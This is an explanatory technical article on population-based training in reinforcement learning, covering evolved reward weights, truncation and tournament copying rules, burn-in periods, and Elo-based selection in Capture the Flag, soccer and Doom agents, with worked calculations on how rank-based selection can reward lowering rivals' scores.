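# Rank-based selection and evolved internal rewards in population-based training

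## How population-based training works and where an evolved reward fits in

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks at once. It periodically compares their scores, replaces weak networks with copies of stronger ones, and slightly changes the copies' training settings. DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way to tune those settings automatically. DeepMind later used PBT to train agents to play a version of Capture the Flag. The settings there included the rewards each agent learned from, so selecting agents that won also selected their rewards.

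Most of what follows concerns reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts in some environment, such as a game) observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that the agent collects more reward over time. The learning algorithm works the same way whatever the reward stands for and wherever it comes from. A person or another process has to set the rewards, for example one point for picking up a flag and minus half a point for being shot.

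A hyperparameter is a setting that affects learning but that the learning algorithm does not change. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update. Results can depend heavily on these settings, and the best value early in training may be a poor one later. Engineers used to try many settings in parallel, which takes a lot of hardware, or one after another, which takes a lot of time. Population-based training (PBT) also starts many runs in parallel, but it copies weights and settings between them during training.

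### The training loop

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a population in which every member has network weights θ, hyperparameters h and a current score. Each member goes round the same cycle, whose stages carry the names of the functions in the algorithm:

1. *Step.* The learning algorithm updates θ once, under the settings in h.
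2. *Eval.* The system measures the member's score. For the game-playing agents in the paper this was the average reward over the last ten episodes of play.
3. *Ready.* The system checks whether the member has trained long enough since its last change for substantial learning to have taken place. The game-playing agents had to wait between 1 million and 10 million steps.
4. *Exploit.* The system compares the member with others in the population and may replace its θ and h with those of a better one.
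5. *Explore.* If a copy took place, the system randomly changes the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each of them by 0.8 or 1.2.

Training then continues from the copied weights, and at the end the designer keeps the member with the highest score. The members do not need to be synchronized, because each one saves its score and weights to shared storage from time to time, and the others read whatever is there.

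PBT changes the hyperparameters while the networks are still learning, so a run produces a schedule of settings rather than one best setting. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional maze and memory games. They compared 40 agents under PBT with 40 agents whose settings they drew at random and left fixed. The best agent averaged 106% of human performance with PBT and 93% without it. Full PBT, which copies both network weights and hyperparameters, did better than copying only one of them. It also did better than training from the start with the settings that PBT had reached by the end.

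### Two objectives in one run

The most important feature of PBT for evolved rewards is that the measure the designer cares about can differ from the objective the learning algorithm follows. Jaderberg and colleagues call the first Q and the second Q̂, and the only condition they state in their 2017 paper is that the two "ought to be correlated". When they trained networks to translate English into German, each network learned by gradient descent, a method of small corrections that needs an objective with a usable slope. The exploit step instead used the BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with a human one and which gradient descent cannot usually optimise directly. PBT raised the BLEU score on the test set to 22.65, from 22.30 with carefully hand-tuned settings.

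A toy example in the same paper is small enough to work by hand. The true objective is

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which has its maximum of 1.2 where both parameters are zero. The learner cannot follow Q. It can read off the value of Q at any point, but it can climb only a surrogate,

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²),

where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. There are two workers, both starting from θ = (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42. One has h = (1, 0) and the other h = (0, 1). (Setting h to (1, 1) would give back the true objective, but the example assumes that nobody knows this, because in real problems there is usually no such setting.)

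Both workers stall when trained independently. The worker with h = (1, 0) drives θ₀ to zero but leaves θ₁ unchanged, because θ₁ has no effect on its surrogate. It finishes at (0, 0.9), where Q is 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The other worker finishes at (0.9, 0) with the same score.

In population-based training, the weaker worker copies the better one's solution every four updates and then slightly shifts its own direction. For example, if the first worker has reached (0.3, 0.9), with Q = 0.30, and the second has reached (0.9, 0.5), with Q = 0.14, the second copies the point (0.3, 0.9) and continues reducing θ₁. When θ₁ has also fallen to 0.3, Q is 1.02, far above anything a separate run could reach, and further rounds bring it to the optimum. Jaderberg and colleagues ran the example with copying alone and with random changes alone, and found that copying accounted for most of the gain. The gain depends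 on the workers continuing to push in different directions. If both had ended up with h = (1, 0), θ₁ would have stayed at 0.9.

Unlike a learning rate, which changes how quickly the learner improves, the hyperparameters h₀ and h₁ in this example change the objective itself. In a game, a reward weight also changes the objective, because it sets how much one kind of event adds to or subtracts from an agent's reward. In their 2017 experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues used PBT to adjust a reward weight and two ordinary settings for Feudal Networks on four Atari games. In these agents, an upper level sets goals and a lower level earns extra reward for pursuing them, and the weight controlled the size of that extra reward. Average performance rose from 147% to 181% of the human level, but because all three settings evolved together, this result does not isolate the reward weight's contribution.

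A PBT run with evolvable rewards therefore contains two optimisation processes. In the inner process, each agent uses reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal reward, which can vary in whatever ways the designer allows. The outer process selects among agents by fitness, the score that determines which agents copy which others. Fitness affects the internal reward only indirectly, because a set of reward weights spreads when agents that learn from it score well.

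### What PBT shares with breeding

The outer process resembles truncation selection, an old method in which a farmer ranks animals on a trait such as milk yield and breeds only from the top fraction. How much the next generation improves depends on how much of the parents' advantage is heritable. If the chosen cows and bulls come from lines that give 1,000 litres a year more than the herd average, and three tenths of that advantage is heritable, their daughters should average about 300 litres more than the herd. The rest of the parents' advantage came from good pasture, good health or luck, which the daughters don't inherit.

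Researchers applied the same rule in evolutionary computing. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes an experiment with 100 simulated creatures, each controlled by a small neural network, in a grid world scattered with food. When the creatures' lives ended, the experimenters ranked them by food eaten and let the best 20 leave five copies each, with small random changes to the network weights. The creatures also learned during their lives, but the experimenters copied the weights each parent was born with, so its offspring did not inherit what it had learned.

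PBT's version of truncation selection ranks the agents by score, and an agent in the bottom 20% copies one drawn at random from the top 20%. The copy includes the network weights, so all the skill one agent has acquired over millions of steps of learning passes to the next. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Jaderberg and colleagues place PBT close to earlier Lamarckian algorithms. This inheritance makes evolved rewards harder to evaluate. A copied agent starts with slightly altered reward weights and all the skill its ancestors built up under earlier ones, and its next score reflects both. A set of reward weights can therefore spread because it helps agents learn, or because the agent that had it was already good.

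Learning can steer evolution even when what is learned is not inherited. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed this with a search problem in which only one combination of 20 connections brought any benefit. Selection alone had almost no differences in fitness to act on. Once individuals could try out some of the connections during their lives, those born closer to the right combination found it sooner and left more offspring.

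In that model, learning and selection had the same target. The grid-world creatures, by contrast, learned to predict what their sensors would register after their next movement, but were selected for the amount of food they ate. Populations that learned to predict nevertheless became better at finding food than populations that did not learn at all. Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that selection favors newborn networks whose foraging improves as they learn to predict. Two creatures may be equally good at finding food at birth, but if learning to predict improves foraging in only one of them, that one eats more over its life and has more descendants. After some generations, the population consists of networks of this kind.

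Inman Harvey argued that the benefit need not involve evolution and learning adapting to each other. Random mutation moves a well-adapted network slightly off its best settings, and almost any further training tends to move it back toward them for a while. Nolfi tested this idea on creatures that had evolved without learning. If Harvey were right, they should also have benefited when they were allowed to learn prediction for the first time, but they became markedly worse at finding food. At least for this small task, the result favours the first explanation, that selection had built up the match between the two objectives, since creatures that had evolved without learning lacked it.

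### Where the idea of evolving a reward comes from

In the grid world the experimenters fixed the learning task, and selection could only find networks that suited it. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let selection change the learning task. Each agent in their simulated world inherited an action network, which chose what to do, and an evaluation network, which rated the agent's situation. Evolution set the starting weights of both. The evaluation network stayed fixed during the agent's life and supplied the signal that trained the action network. Agents whose inherited evaluations led them towards food and away from danger learned useful behaviour and left descendants.

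Ackley and Littman had a working system but no general account of what makes one inherited reward better than another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied one, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended it the following year. Take an agent with a given learning algorithm, a range of environments it may be born into, and a fitness function F that assigns a number to the agent's whole life history. The optimal reward function is then

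r* = arg max over r of the expected value of F(history),

where the history is what results when the agent lives in one of those environments and learns from r. There are two searches here, one inside the other. The agent searches for a good policy given its reward, and the outer search looks for the reward whose learners end up with the highest fitness.

The obvious candidate for r is fitness itself. If fitness is the amount of food eaten, the reward would be for eating alone. The outer search can choose this candidate too, so by definition r* can never do worse. Singh and colleagues tested whether another reward does appreciably better, using a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. Fitness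 is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 time steps. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that it builds from experience. The model has a built-in fault. It treats the bird's current observation as the complete state, so it cannot keep track of which corridors the bird has just searched.

The outer search could give weight to being fed and to doing something the bird had not done lately in that spot. The results are averages over 200 simulated worlds.

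| Reward the bird learned from | Weight on being fed | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms, which was what the experimenters were counting, ate about one in its life, far fewer than a bird that wandered at random. Its faulty model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor, and just enough on eating to make it eat when it reached a worm.

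An internal reward can be hard to balance. In an experiment from the 2009 paper, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while thirsty, and the water was in a different corner from the food. Of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh, Lewis and Barto tried, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward penalized thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness. The best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rewards that put too much weight on not being thirsty produced agents that drank at the expense of eating.

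Singh and colleagues state that an agent would need no reward except fitness if it lived long enough in an unchanging world and its learning algorithm were sure to find the best policy. Evolved rewards make up for what the learner lacks, whether time, information or a sound model of its surroundings. A good reward for one learner may therefore be a bad one for another, or for the same learner later, which is a reason to let rewards keep changing during training, as PBT can. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) starts from a similar concern, that fixed reward functions limit how far agents can adapt when their surroundings change.

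These experiments show that rewards better than fitness exist for limited learners, but not whether a population of a few dozen agents, copying one another during training, would find them. The worlds were tiny, the experimenters chose which features a reward could contain, and they found the best rewards by testing large numbers of candidates rather than through evolution.

In each of them, the agent also lives alone. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats, and no other bird can change that number. The games in the 2017 PBT experiments were similar. The exploit step ranked the agents against each other, but each agent played its own copy of the game, so it could rise in the ranking only by playing better. When agents share a game, an agent can also rise because its rivals do badly, so a reward for making them do badly can spread along with the rewards for skill. Which rewards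 survive if copying depends on an agent's standing against others?

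## Choosing who copies whom

Every population-based training run needs a rule that uses agents' scores to decide whose network is replaced, whose network replaces it, and how large a lead in score is needed for the replacement to happen. Evolved rewards depend on this rule because a set of reward weights can spread only when one agent copies another. Some rules rank the whole population, while others compare agents two at a time.

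### Ranking the whole population

Jaderberg and colleagues came to favour truncation selection in 2017, with the bottom 20% of agents copying from the top 20%. In a population of 30, the bottom six copy from the top six, and the 18 in between keep their networks and settings. If all 30 reach the exploit step together (in practice each agent becomes ready at its own time), each of the top six is copied once on average. But because the bottom six choose at random, each top agent has a (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, chance of not being copied, so typically two of the six are not copied in a given round. The first-ranked agent is no more likely to be copied than the sixth, and the 24th is as safe from replacement as the seventh.

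A better lineage still spreads fast. If one agent and all its copies always outrank everyone else, the lineage grows on average from one member to two, four and then eight in three rounds. By then it fills all six top places, so it gains six members a round and makes up the whole population after about seven rounds. The founder's reward weights spread with its skill, apart from random changes along the way.

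Truncation overwrites six agents per round, however close the scores are. If all 30 agents were equally good, luck would determine their ranks and the copying would continue at the same rate. Even an agent that plays badly avoids being overwritten if six others rank below it.

### Comparing two agents at a time

In a binary tournament, each ready agent draws one other agent at random and copies it if it has a better score. With 30 agents, this overwrites an average of 15 per round, since a middle-ranked agent has an even chance of drawing a better one. Even the second-best agent has a 1 in 29 chance of losing its network.

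The extra turnover does not speed up progress. If scores follow a bell curve and copies perform as well as their parents, one round of truncation at 20% and one round of binary tournament each raise the population's average score by 0.56 standard deviations, but the tournament overwrites two and a half times as many agents. Many of its copies replace a mediocre agent with a slightly better one, and each destroys a network and its settings that might have become useful later.

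Both rules can mistake luck for skill when scores are noisy. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a rule with a statistical check. Each ready agent again draws one other at random, but it copies only if the other's average over the last ten episodes is higher and the difference passes Welch's t-test. The test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

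where m is an agent's average reward, s the standard deviation of its rewards and n the number of episodes. Take two agents that average 60 and 50 over ten episodes each. If both have a standard deviation of 10, t is 10/4.47, or 2.24. That is above the threshold of about 2.1 for samples of this size at the conventional 5% level, so the weaker agent copies. If both have a standard deviation of 20, t is only 1.12 and nothing happens.

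The check protects a good agent that has had a bad run. But ten episodes are enough to detect only large differences, so a setting that improves play by a few per cent may go a long time without being copied. The translation networks in the 2017 paper used this rule.

### Rules for agents that play each other

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known run with evolved rewards, in which 30 agents were trained to play Capture the Flag. Periodically, the system drew a second agent for each agent and used Elo ratings, which are skill numbers fitted to match results, to estimate how often a team made up only of the first agent would beat a team made up only of the second. This was not truncation in the strict sense, because the rule did not rank the population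 or set a fixed share of losers.

The threshold for copying was a win probability of 70%, but the preprint's wording leaves its direction unclear. If an agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%", the losing agent copied the better one. Three readings are possible, and they would produce very different runs:

- **Every agent copies unless it is at least a 70% favourite.** An agent with a 60% chance of winning would then copy a weaker one. In a closely matched population, where all estimates lie between 30% and 70%, every comparison would end in a copy no matter who was better, and there would be no selection at all. The words "losing" and "better" in the same sentence count against this reading.
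- **The weaker agent of the pair copies.** Its chance of winning is below 50% by definition, so it is always below 70% too. The rule would amount to a binary tournament on Elo ratings, in which the smallest lead is enough.
- **The weaker agent copies only if the stronger one would win at least 70% of the time.** Agents would then copy only when clearly outclassed, and copying would stop once the population was evenly matched.

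The last reading is the most plausible because it is the only one in which the 70% figure serves a purpose, but it requires "less than 70%" to be a mistake for "more than 70%" or "less than 30%". The choice of reading affects which rewards survive. With a wide threshold, several sets of reward weights can persist together as long as none produces agents that win 70% of their games against the others, whereas in a tournament a small advantage is enough to drive the others out. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to pick a reading and report it.

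*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) later used the same form of selection with a clearer threshold, training 32 agents to play simulated soccer in teams of two. A ready agent drew one other at random and replaced its own network with a copy of that agent's if its expected win rate against it was below 0.47. A weaker agent therefore kept its network only if the two were almost evenly matched.

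In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained populations of eight agents to play the shooting game Doom, using a copying rule that combines ranking with a threshold. Every 5 million frames of play, the worst 30% of agents (about two) copied the network weights of agents drawn at random from the best 30% (also about two). In duels, where one agent plays another, the system skipped the copy if the two agents' win rates differed by less than 0.35. They added this condition to keep the population diverse.

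That account comes from the paper's appendix. The main text describes a different rule, in which an agent copies the single best agent if its own win rate is less than half of the best agent's. The two rules can give different results. If the best agent wins 90% of its games and a weak one wins 50%, the gap of 0.40 is large enough for a copy under the appendix rule, but not under the main-text rule, because 50% is more than half of 90%. If the best agent wins 50% and the weak one 20%, the weak agent copies under the main-text rule but not under the appendix rule.

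### What a copy inherits and what changes

The Capture the Flag agents copied both network weights and settings, reward weights included, as full PBT did in 2017.

When a soccer agent copied a better one, it took the whole network but inherited settings by crossover, a term from genetics for mixing the genes of two parents. For each setting, the agent had an even chance of keeping its own value or taking the better agent's. It could thus end up with a strong player's network and reward for scoring, but keep its own reward for moving toward the ball. Crossover makes a useless reward weight less likely to spread just because it belongs to a good player. The weight has only an even chance of being passed on at each copy, and it is soon tested in other combinations. However, crossover can also split up reward weights that work well only together.

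After a copy comes the explore step. As an alternative to multiplying every setting by 0.8 or 1.2, Jaderberg and colleagues also considered redrawing settings at random from their original range. For image generators they used larger steps, halving or doubling the learning rates. The later runs left most settings alone at any one copy:

| Run | Agents | Who copies | Random change to each setting | Minimum wait |
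|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the 2017 paper | 10–80 | Bottom 20% from top 20%, or an agent that fails a t-test against one other | Always, × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 1–10 million steps |
| Capture the Flag | 30 | Weaker agent of a pair, with a 70% threshold | 5% chance of ±20% | 1,000 games |
| Soccer | 32 | Agent with an expected win rate below 0.47 against one other | 10% chance, on a scale of 20% | 400 million frames |
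| Doom | 8 | Worst 30% from best 30%; in duels only if win rates differ by at least 0.35 | 15% chance of × 1.2 or ÷ 1.2 | 5 million frames |

Two of these runs had exceptions. In Capture the Flag, the setting for how often the slower part of the agent's memory updated was a whole number, which the system redrew from the range 5 to 19. In soccer, Liu and colleagues kept some settings within fixed limits so they stayed valid.

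In the Doom run, the random changes applied to the bottom 70% of the population, whether or not an agent had just copied another. An agent in the middle of the ranking could therefore keep its network and continue learning under new reward weights, while the top 30% kept their reward weights unchanged.

The rewards in Capture the Flag evolve slowly because of the 5% chance of change. Each agent had 13 reward weights. If each weight has an independent 5% chance of changing, a copy inherits all 13 unchanged with probability 0.95¹³, or 51%. Training lasted about 450,000 games per agent with at least 1,000 games between changes, so a lineage could pass through at most about 450 explore steps. Any one weight would change at most about 22 times on average.

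Changes of plus or minus 20% also have a slight downward bias, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. Without any selection, a weight that goes up 11 times and down 11 times ends at 64% of its starting value. The Doom rule avoids this, since multiplying by 1.2 and dividing by 1.2 cancel out. None of these multiplications can turn a reward into a penalty or make a zero weight nonzero, so the signs the designer chooses at the start are permanent.

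### Why a fresh copy has to wait

Right after a copy, the new agent plays exactly as its parent does. Any change to its reward weights has had no effect yet, because reward weights influence play only through learning. A comparison at this point would measure only the parent's skill. Burn-in is the training time an agent gets before the next change, so that its new settings can affect its score.

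In Capture the Flag, the burn-in was 1,000 games. At 4,500 actions per game, that gave an agent 4.5 million steps of experience under its new rewards, which is within the 1 to 10 million steps that Jaderberg and colleagues used for single-player games. They used 2,000 training steps for translation networks and 5,000 for image generators.

The soccer run had the most elaborate schedule. An agent could not copy another until it had processed 2 billion frames, and it then had to process 400 million more between checks. An agent that had recently copied another also had to process 400 million frames before it could pass on its own network, which kept untested random changes from spreading quickly through several agents. In populations that trained for 50 billion frames, each agent had about 120 chances to copy.

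Ratings are another reason to wait. In the soccer pseudocode, Liu and colleagues copy the parent's network weights and settings but not its Elo rating, so a new copy would start with the low rating of the agent it replaced. Ratings moved by at most 0.1 points per match because individual soccer results are very noisy. An expected win rate of 0.47 corresponds to a gap of about 21 points, which a copy would need at least hundreds of matches to close. Without a burn-in, the system could overwrite the new copy because of its predecessor's defeats. The soccer agents also learned from a store of recorded play, and after each copy they stopped learning until the store had filled with fresh games.

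A longer burn-in makes each comparison more informative but leaves time for fewer of them. The length of the burn-in also determines which rewards can succeed. A reward weight that makes an agent worse for 2,000 games and much better afterwards has little chance if comparisons begin after 1,000.

### How much the choices matter

The oldest evidence is the 2017 comparison with random search, where randomly drawn settings stay fixed. On DeepMind Lab, PBT did better on 12 of the 15 levels, equally well on one and slightly worse on two. Its effect was large in a maze where the agent had to remember the location of a goal (149% against 114%) and absent in one of the memory tests (66% with both methods). On six small tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II, where PBT could adjust only the learning rate, it raised the average from 36% to 39% of the human score.

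Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the spread of chance discoveries. When one agent happens to discover something useful, others soon copy its network, and the whole population benefits. However, the lucky agent's settings spread too. The comparison also favors PBT, because fixed random settings are a fairly weak baseline. PBT's advantage was much smaller against the carefully hand-tuned schedule for translation.

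An experiment with 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels separated the two things that agents copy. The scores are percentages of human performance, and the averages in the last row weight the four levels equally.

| Level | Random search | Copy settings only | Copy network weights only | Copy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match (memory) | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze (memory) | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
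| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Copying both came first on three levels and a close second on the fourth. Jaderberg and colleagues write that copying good network weights alone also brings some improvement. These scores support that on the two memory levels, but on the other two, the agents that copied only weights did worse than random search. Their average score was also worse. With only four levels and no measure of spread, the order of the partial versions is uncertain.

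Copying settings alone had the lowest average, perhaps because settings that suit an advanced network are wrong for a weaker one. Reward weights might likewise be useful only to an agent that already has certain skills. The experiment did not test this, since it evolved only the learning rate, the strength of a term that encourages varied actions, and the length of experience the agent learned from at one time.

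Jaderberg and colleagues compared truncation directly with binary tournament on image generation. They trained 45 generative adversarial networks, each a pair in which one network produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Fitness was a version of the Inception score, an automatic rating of image quality. Truncation reached 6.80 and binary tournament 6.77, against 6.38 without PBT. The gap between the two rules was wider on a related score not used for selection, where truncation reached 6.89 and tournament 6.74. Early Atari experiments showed the same pattern. Either rule was far better than none, and the difference between them was small, although the tournament overwrites many more networks.

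Population size made a larger difference. The next table shows PBT's gain over random search with the same number of agents on the four Atari games, with PBT using truncation selection throughout. Each figure compares the best agents of the two methods, averaged over three runs.

| Game | 10 agents | 20 agents | 40 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
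| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |

With ten agents, two copy from two others in each round, and PBT was worse than random search on two of the games. Copying quickly reduces a population this small to variants of one or two agents, which leaves little variation to select from. With 20 or more agents, PBT beat random search on every game, and Jaderberg and colleagues found 20 to 40 enough for consistent gains. A population of eight still produced strong Doom agents, which beat the game's built-in opponents in every match at the highest difficulty. However, there was no comparison run without PBT, so it is unclear how much the copying contributed.

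The share of agents that copy in each round appears to matter less. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, adapted PBT to problems with several goals, such as a classifier that should be both accurate and fair. Their system ranks networks by whether any other network is at least as good on every goal and better on one, and then applies truncation. In their main experiments, 32 networks went through an exploit step after every two passes over the training data. They tried replacing 10%, 25% and 50% of the population, or about 3, 8 and 16 networks per round. Replacing 25% was slightly better than the alternatives, but all three beat the leading rival method. (Dushatskiy and colleagues credit the figure of 25% to the 2017 paper, where it is 20%.)

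The bell-curve calculation helps explain why the differences were small. Replacing 10% of a population raises its average by 0.35 standard deviations per round, replacing 25% by 0.64 and replacing 50% by 0.80. Doubling the share from 25% to 50% therefore speeds up progress by only a quarter but discards twice as many networks. The explore rule also had only a slight effect. Moving a setting a few places along a list of allowed values worked a little better than redrawing it at random. Population size again mattered more, and results kept improving from 16 networks to 32 and 64.

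For a new run, truncation at 20% to 25% with at least 20 agents has the best support, and extra computing power is better used to add agents than to tune the share replaced. This advice comes from experiments where no agent could affect another's score. The thresholds in the Capture the Flag, soccer and Doom duel papers were designed for agents that do affect each other, but none of these papers compares its threshold with an alternative.

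## Choosing the score: own results or standing against others

A copying rule compares scores, so the designer has to decide what the scores measure. The Atari runs used points, while the Capture the Flag and soccer runs used Elo ratings. Both kinds of selection could be called relative, which can mean two things. A score is relative if it depends on how other agents play, as a win rate or an Elo rating does, and a copying rule is relative if it uses only comparisons between scores, whatever they measure.

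### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose ten agents score 1 through 10, and the system overwrites the networks of the bottom two. If the agent on 2 improves by 1.5, it reaches 3.5 and overtakes the agent on 3, which loses its network instead. But the agent on 2 can also survive without improving, by lowering the score of the agent on 3 by 1.5. The bottom two then have 1 and 1.5. The population's total score rises from 55 to 56.5 in the first case and falls to 53.5 in the second, but the ranking gives the agent on 2 the same reward in both.

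Raising or lowering every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. If the agent with a score of 2 found a way to raise every score by 1.5, it would still be ninth out of ten and lose its network. If the system instead used a fixed threshold and overwrote every agent that scored below 2.5, that agent could save itself by raising its own score or everyone's, but harming the agent with a score of 3 would not help it.

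| What can save a low-scoring agent | Others cannot affect its score, nor it theirs | Agents can affect each other's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bar | Raising its own score | Raising its own score |
| Ranking or pairwise comparison | Raising its own score | Raising its own score or lowering a rival's |

Most copying rules belong in the bottom row, including some that do not rank the whole population. The t-test rule from 2017 uses the difference between two averages, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) divides agents into sub-populations and pairs some members of each with outsiders for comparison. An agent that scores at least as well as the outsider keeps its network, however low both scores are. In *Hyperagents* (2026), where agents produce new agents by modifying themselves, the size of a lead matters. An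 agent is more likely to become a parent the further its score is above the current leaders' average, and less likely the more working offspring it already has. If agents in such a system could affect each other's scores, an agent could still improve its chances by lowering the leaders' average.

### When agents train apart

The Atari runs belong in the bottom-left cell because each agent played its own copy of the game. An agent could rise in the ranking only by scoring more points or because others did worse for reasons unrelated to it, so rank-based selection rewarded absolute skill. The reward weight that evolved in those runs could not have spread by making agents harm each other.

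The highest-scoring agent may not be the best one to copy. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares parents with their offspring in four pools, each containing four agents from different evolutionary methods. Each parent produced three modified offspring. In all four pools, the parent with the highest test score was not the one whose offspring improved most on average. This is weak evidence against selecting by score, because the same result would occur about 32% of the time (0.75⁴) if score and later improvement were unrelated. High scorers also have less room to improve, and some owe their scores partly to luck. But the comparison does separate an agent's present skill from its capacity to improve, and reward weights affect that capacity.

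### Turning team results into ratings

When agents play each other, a raw win rate depends on whom they happened to meet. Elo ratings correct for this by estimating every agent's strength on a common scale. Jaderberg and colleagues extended the chess formula to Capture the Flag by assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the sum of the blue players' ratings minus the sum of the red players' ratings. The system fits the ratings to make the observed results as likely as possible, counting a draw as half a win. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every agent's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

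In the exploit step, the formula predicts the result of a match between two copies of agent i and two copies of agent j. If their ratings are ψᵢ and ψⱼ, then D = 2(ψᵢ − ψⱼ), twice the gap between the two agents. A 70% chance of winning requires D = 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points, so the agents' ratings must differ by about 74 points.

Liu and colleagues averaged the teammates' ratings in soccer instead of summing them. A team of two copies of an agent then has the same rating as the agent itself, so the rating gap between two agents isn't doubled. Soccer's 47% threshold therefore corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.53/0.47), or about 21 points.

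| Rating gap between two agents | Stronger agent's chance in Capture the Flag | Stronger agent's chance in soccer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 56% | 53% |
| 74 | 70% | 60% |
| 100 | 76% | 64% |
| 200 | 91% | 76% |

The 74-point threshold in Capture the Flag and the 21-point threshold in soccer are therefore on different scales. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a 147-point difference on the soccer scale, so the Capture the Flag threshold is about seven times as large as the soccer one.

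The exploit step in Capture the Flag also relied on the predicted result of a match between two teams of copies, which never took place in training. Each training game had four different agents, so two copies of the same agent never played together. The prediction came entirely from games between mixed teams, and it is accurate only to the extent that teammates' strengths add up. An agent that is excellent at stealing flags but never defends may earn a high rating with partners who guard the flag, while two copies of it would leave their own flag unguarded. Its network and reward weights could spread through the population before the problem showed up in many games. Elo also rates all agents on a single scale of strength, which fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

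### Why the average rating does not show progress

A population's average win rate against itself is always 50% if a draw counts as half a win, however well or badly its members play. The average soccer rating also stays fixed, because the winners of a match gain as many points as the losers lose. A flat average therefore does not mean that training has stalled, and an agent whose rating stays constant may have improved greatly along with everyone else.

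To measure progress, the researchers needed opponents from outside the population. Jaderberg and colleagues included the game's built-in bots in their evaluation matches and fixed one bot's rating at 1,000. Liu and colleagues tested their soccer agents against three teams they had trained earlier. Neither set of opponents affected which agents were copied. An agent could pass on its reward weights by being stronger than the others in its population, even if the population as a whole was not improving.

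### Whom an agent is measured against

In Capture the Flag, the system drew one agent at random for each training game and then chose three more, favouring agents of similar skill. The chance of choosing a given agent was proportional to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6,

where p is the first agent's predicted chance of beating the other. This is a normal curve centred on an even match. Compared with an equally strong agent, one that the first agent would beat 67% of the time is 0.61 times as likely to be chosen, and one that it would beat 83% of the time is 0.14 times as likely. An agent that would almost certainly win or lose is only about a ninetieth as likely. The system then divided the four players into teams at random, so each of the three similar agents had a one in three chance of becoming the first agent's teammate.

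Jaderberg and colleagues wanted the outcome of each game to be uncertain, because an agent learns little from a game with a predictable result. Their matchmaking therefore had agents play mostly with and against others of similar skill. Strong and weak agents both win about half their games under this system, so raw win rate would be almost useless as fitness. Elo ratings can still separate the two groups through a chain of results, because weak agents lose to average ones and average ones lose to strong ones. But the exploit step could compare any two agents in the population, including pairs that had hardly ever met, and for those pairs the comparison depended on the whole chain being right.

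The soccer system drew all four players uniformly at random, so every agent faced roughly the same mix of opponents. This made win rates easier to interpret but led to more one-sided games.

Skill-based matchmaking also affects which rivals an agent can harm. In the ten-agent example, the agent on 2 can gain by lowering the score of the agent on 3, but gains nothing by taking 1.5 points off the agent on 10. Matchmaking by skill would often put the agents on 2 and 3 in the same game. Under truncation selection, in a game where players can hurt each other's scores, agents near the cutoff would then regularly meet the rivals they needed to overtake.

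### Why sabotaging a teammate does not pay

In a match that one side wins and the other loses, harming the opponent helps one's own side, so preventing an opponent from scoring is part of playing well. Harming a teammate hurts one's own side, but an agent may still benefit from it because teammates also compete for survival in the population. Team ratings remove most of this incentive because both teammates share the result.

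In the soccer ratings, for example, an even match moved ratings by 0.05 points, half the maximum. Suppose each player on a team receives the full change, and an agent ruins its teammate's game so that a win becomes a defeat. Both lose 0.05 points instead of gaining 0.05, so each ends up 0.1 points lower than if they had won, and the gap between them stays the same. Each opponent ends up 0.1 points higher. The saboteur therefore gains on no other agent, and it loses 0.2 points relative to each opponent and 0.1 relative to the 28 agents that did not play.

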